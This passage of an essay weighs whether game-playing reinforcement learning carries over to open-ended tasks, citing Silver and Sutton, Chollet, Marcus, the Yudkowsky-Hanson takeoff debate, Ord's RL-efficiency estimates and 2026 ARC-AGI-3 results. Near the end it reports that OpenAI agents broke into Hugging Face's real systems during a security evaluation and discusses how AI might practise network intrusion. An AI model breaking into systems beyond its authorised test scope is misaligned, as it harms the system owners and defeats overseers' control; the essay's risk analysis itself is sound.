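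David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, write in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that the game-playing methods did not carry over to real-world problems. The methods handled closed problems with one precisely defined reward, whereas real problems are open-ended and have many rewards that seem poorly defined. Silver and Sutton think agents can overcome this by learning over long periods from measurable consequences, such as exam results for a tutoring agent or heart rate and sleep for a health agent. Users would say what they wanted, and their feedback would adjust how the agent combined those measurements.

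Their best existing example is AlphaProof, DeepMind's mathematics program. It started with about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proving system. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The proving system checks each step exactly and costs little to run, so it provides roughly the kind of feedback that the rules provide in chess. AlphaProof extends the AlphaZero approach to a subject people care about, but it doesn't test the approach where exact feedback is missing.

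Some of the other rewards Silver and Sutton propose would be much slower. They suggest that an agent trying to reduce global warming could learn from carbon dioxide measurements. But there is only one atmosphere, it responds over years, and many things besides the agent affect it. An agent looking for stronger materials could test thousands of candidates at once in a simulator, as long as the simulator was accurate. Silver and Sutton accept that learning from the physical world can be slow, and say that the time needed for physical experiments may act as a "natural brake" on AI self-improvement.

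### Skill, intelligence and built-in knowledge

AI researcher François Chollet had a different objection to drawing lessons from games. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), his paper on how to compare people and machines, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how unfamiliar the tasks are. Skill is only the product of this process. A developer who gives a system unlimited experience or built-in knowledge can make it highly skilled even if it has "little-to-no generalization power".

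By Chollet's definition, a grandmaster who reached AlphaZero's strength would be far more intelligent than AlphaZero, which needed millions of games to get there. KataGo's trouble with rings of stones is the kind of failure to expect if his argument is right.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet written as a dialogue, questions whether the ordinary idea of intelligence comes down to efficient learning, though one speaker finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. This disagreement may not matter for judging danger. A program that could break into a bank's computers would be just as dangerous if it had needed a million practice attempts to learn how. Chollet's distinction matters more when the program meets something it did not practise. Unusual defences might stop a skilled but narrow program, while a program that learned efficiently could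 adapt to them.

In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, calls DeepMind's claims that AlphaZero started from a blank slate "overstated" and argues that AI research should pay more attention to innate knowledge. AlphaZero did start with the rules and with tree search. The counterargument is that DeepMind could supply these easily, and that almost the same set worked for chess, shogi and Go. AlphaStar is stronger evidence for Marcus's view, since in DeepMind's tests it was weaker than StarCraft II's Very Easy bot when it had no human games to learn from.

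Marcus's argument is weak support for the reassuring view that AI can't do much, though it is sometimes used that way. If the right built-in knowledge greatly reduces the experience a program needs, developers can add that knowledge. EMPA's designers did so, and it learned most of its 90 small games about as efficiently as people do.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson had argued since 2008 about how suddenly AI might overtake people. A sudden takeoff is known in slang as "foom". Hanson expected progress to depend on many specialised components and much accumulated knowledge, so that no single project would pull far ahead. Yudkowsky expected a few changes in a system's basic design to matter much more. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he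 works, he counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. The program used none of the centuries of human Go knowledge, and it was stronger than earlier versions with a simpler design.

He anticipated the objection that Go is a closed system in which a program can play itself, and replied that people still took centuries to learn it. Comparing those centuries with three days holds up fairly well even if we count games instead of time. If 10,000 people had each played 100 games a year for a century, they would have played 100 million games, about twenty times as many as AlphaGo Zero played in its three days. These numbers are invented, but the real total was probably larger. AlphaGo Zero needed far more games than any one player, but probably far fewer than all the players whose accumulated knowledge it replaced.

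Hanson replied that programmers have long had simple tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another such tool, and thought most work in the economy needs complicated combinations of them. This seems right if we consider only AlphaGo Zero, because a program that masters one board game at a time is little evidence of whether a single design could handle the wide range of jobs in the economy.

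The two disagree most about how much a system must learn from the world. Yudkowsky conceded that progress might be slow if the facts people have collected over centuries are very hard to learn even for an AI that thinks extremely fast. He described this as an assumption on which the world's survival would depend, and wanted people to write it down and watch for evidence against it. The assumption is supported by the fact that fast thinking can't shorten a one-year medical trial, but weakened by the fact that an AI can read the results of trials people have already run.

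AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* lists evidence that would change Hanson's mind, including large single innovations that greatly improve a system's performance. He also suggested tracking how quickly US jobs are automated. Language models fit the description of a large single innovation better than AlphaGo Zero did, because one training method gave them some competence in many subjects.

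### How little a pass or fail teaches

Language models get most of that breadth from pre-training, in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make the model better at tasks such as mathematics and programming. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compared how much a model can learn from each method.

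Early in pre-training, each token can supply at most about 16 bits of information. By the end, the model can guess most of the text, and Ord puts the figure at about 3 bits. In reinforcement learning, the model may write thousands of tokens before finding out whether it succeeded, and a pass or fail carries one bit at most. The difference grows with the length of the task:

| Tokens written for one task | Most a pass or fail can teach | Most that late pre-training on as many tokens can teach |
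|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 bit | 30,000 bits |
| 1 million | 1 bit | 3 million bits |

Ord points out that these are upper limits, and that some bits are worth more than others. The exact wording of a careless internet comment may teach a model nothing useful, but knowing whether a solution worked nearly always helps. Developers can also give partial credit. AlphaZero avoided the problem because its search produced a training target for every move, in addition to the result of each game. The limit is therefore most serious for long tasks whose intermediate steps can't be judged.

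Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning works so well, despite supplying so little information, because it teaches narrow skills in great depth. DeepMind's Go program was superhuman but could not have played noughts and crosses, and training an Atari program on one game usually made it harder for it to learn another. He therefore expects models to keep improving on the tasks that developers choose for reinforcement learning, with fewer unplanned gains on other tasks.

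Ord's other argument is about cost. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he uses OpenAI's published results to estimate that giving a model about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning improves it as much as letting it use 100 times as much computation to answer. Developers could make increases that large while they were starting from a low base, but he expects them to become impractical soon. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. KataGo lowered that cost in Go, but this doesn't show that the same will happen with language models.

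### Learning unfamiliar games in a few moves

If Ord is right about breadth, today's models should do badly at games that their developers did not prepare them for. Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation built a test that bears on this. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small puzzle games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares. The player can press a few keys, click on a square or undo a move. No one explains the rules or the goal, and the designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, so the player has to work out what to do by trying things and watching what happens. The foundation keeps most of the games private so that developers can't train on them.

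The score measures how few actions the player needs. If a good human tester completed a level in *h* actions and the AI took *a*, the AI's score for the level is

min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

An AI that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 50 scores 4%. The test stops an AI at about five times as many actions as the person took. Later levels carry more weight, so in a game with five levels the first is worth a fifteenth of the total.

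Anthropic's Opus 4.6, the best model at the March 2026 release, scored 0.50% according to the paper's April revision. A model would get that score by finishing the first level at human speed in about one of every thirteen five-level games, and nothing else. The paper's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, not that a typical person would finish them all.

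By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. This harness is the software ARC Prize uses to connect every company's model to the games, and it lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. EconoTimes (2026) still reported both figures at the end of October.

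Headlines compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%. Memory matters a great deal, since Astra scored 96.7% with the second harness even when its reasoning effort was set to none. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a similar effect in July. The Standard harness is fairer for comparing Astra with other models, but the second may be fairer for comparing it with a person, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

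With its memory preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The comparison group came from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize had not selected for skill at puzzles. ARC Prize had wrongly expected that AI systems would need many more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games.

The result is strong evidence against the claim that deep learning always needs more experience than people do. Double DQN, an older algorithm, had needed far more actions than people on most simple video games. Astra started ARC-AGI-3's games with knowledge from its earlier training, and like a person it could use that knowledge to form a theory of the game. In a separate test that let it write code, it in effect wrote its own simulator of one game by building a maze solver, adding rules for combat and moving guards,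 and checking its predictions against what happened.

But the count of actions starts only when the game does, so it leaves out all of Astra's earlier text and practice, which must exceed anything a person could read or do in a lifetime. Astra is sample-efficient on a new game in the way a grandmaster is on a new chess variant, and the result doesn't show that it learned its general skills efficiently. For the budget test, though, the earlier training is a shared cost. If a company spends $1 billion on general training and then uses the model for 10,000 tasks, each task costs $100,000 plus the cost of its own practice.

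Astra may also have practised on games like these. The foundation's designers believe models practised on their earlier puzzles, in which each colour was stored as a number. Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colours for those numbers in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned them, so it had probably seen such puzzles before. *ARC-AGI-3* has private games that differ from the public ones, which makes this kind of preparation less useful, but a developer could still have generated many thousands of similar games and trained on those. If OpenAI did so, the score would be weaker evidence of how well Astra handles unfamiliar games, and weaker evidence against Ord's prediction about breadth.

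Astra was also expensive to run. Its 62.7% score cost $26,098 over 55 games, or about $475 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they tried and $5 more for each one they finished. Astra took very few actions but used a great deal of computation on each, whereas AlphaZero played huge numbers of games that each took little computation.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. Its games have fixed rules and definite endings, and they respond the same way every time, so they share several of the features that made Go easy. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes a bolder claim from Brockman, now OpenAI's president, that people may look back on this model as the point when artificial general intelligence was created. The article also reports researchers' doubts about how much the special harness contributed. Fast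 learning in closed puzzles is an advance on what reinforcement learning could do in 2019, but it is weak evidence about tasks where goals are unclear and consequences take months to appear.

### Which dangerous skills a program could practise

According to *ARC-AGI-3*, current AI systems can automate work only if the model already knows enough about the subject and its answers can be checked exactly. Knowledge reduces the experience needed, and an exact check makes each attempt easy to learn from. Some dangerous skills meet both conditions.

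Breaking into computer systems is probably the clearest case. A developer can run copies of a program on its own machines, let a model attack them, and check automatically whether it got in. The developer can also run attempts in parallel and reset failed ones in moments. According to OpenAI's own figures, relayed by the programmer Simon Willison, Astra scored 100% on the security test ExploitBench and 42.4% on another, ExploitGym, up from 78.5% and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. We can't tell from these scores how much of the improvement came from practice of this kind.

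A practice network is still a simulator, and it may lack the defenders and unexpected configurations of real networks. Even so, skills learned in simulation seem to carry over at least partly. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into the real systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation the previous month.

An attacker also needs less reliability than most users of AI. A self-driving car that failed once in a hundred trips would be useless, but a program that succeeded in breaking into a network once in a hundred attempts could be very dangerous. If the attempts were independent and nobody responded to the failures, 300 attempts would give it a 95% chance of getting in at least once. KataGo is a poor choice for a match against someone who knows how to exploit its weakness. A program with similar gaps would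 also be a poor choice for guarding a network, but the gaps might hardly matter in an attacker that chose its own targets.

Developing a new biological weapon is different, because testing an idea requires physical experiments. These take time, use scarce materials and can give ambiguous results, and running more copies of the program doesn't make each experiment finish sooner. Silver and Sutton make the same point about new drugs, which need real trials however good the AI-assisted design is. A program that had to learn this skill through millions of its own attempts would fail the budget test by a wide margin.

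The shortage of feedback makes it hard for a program to go beyond what people know. That is only partly reassuring, because trial and error isn't the only way to learn, and much of the danger could come from what people already know. A language model can absorb what scientists have written and pass it on to someone with a laboratory, without running any experiments itself.
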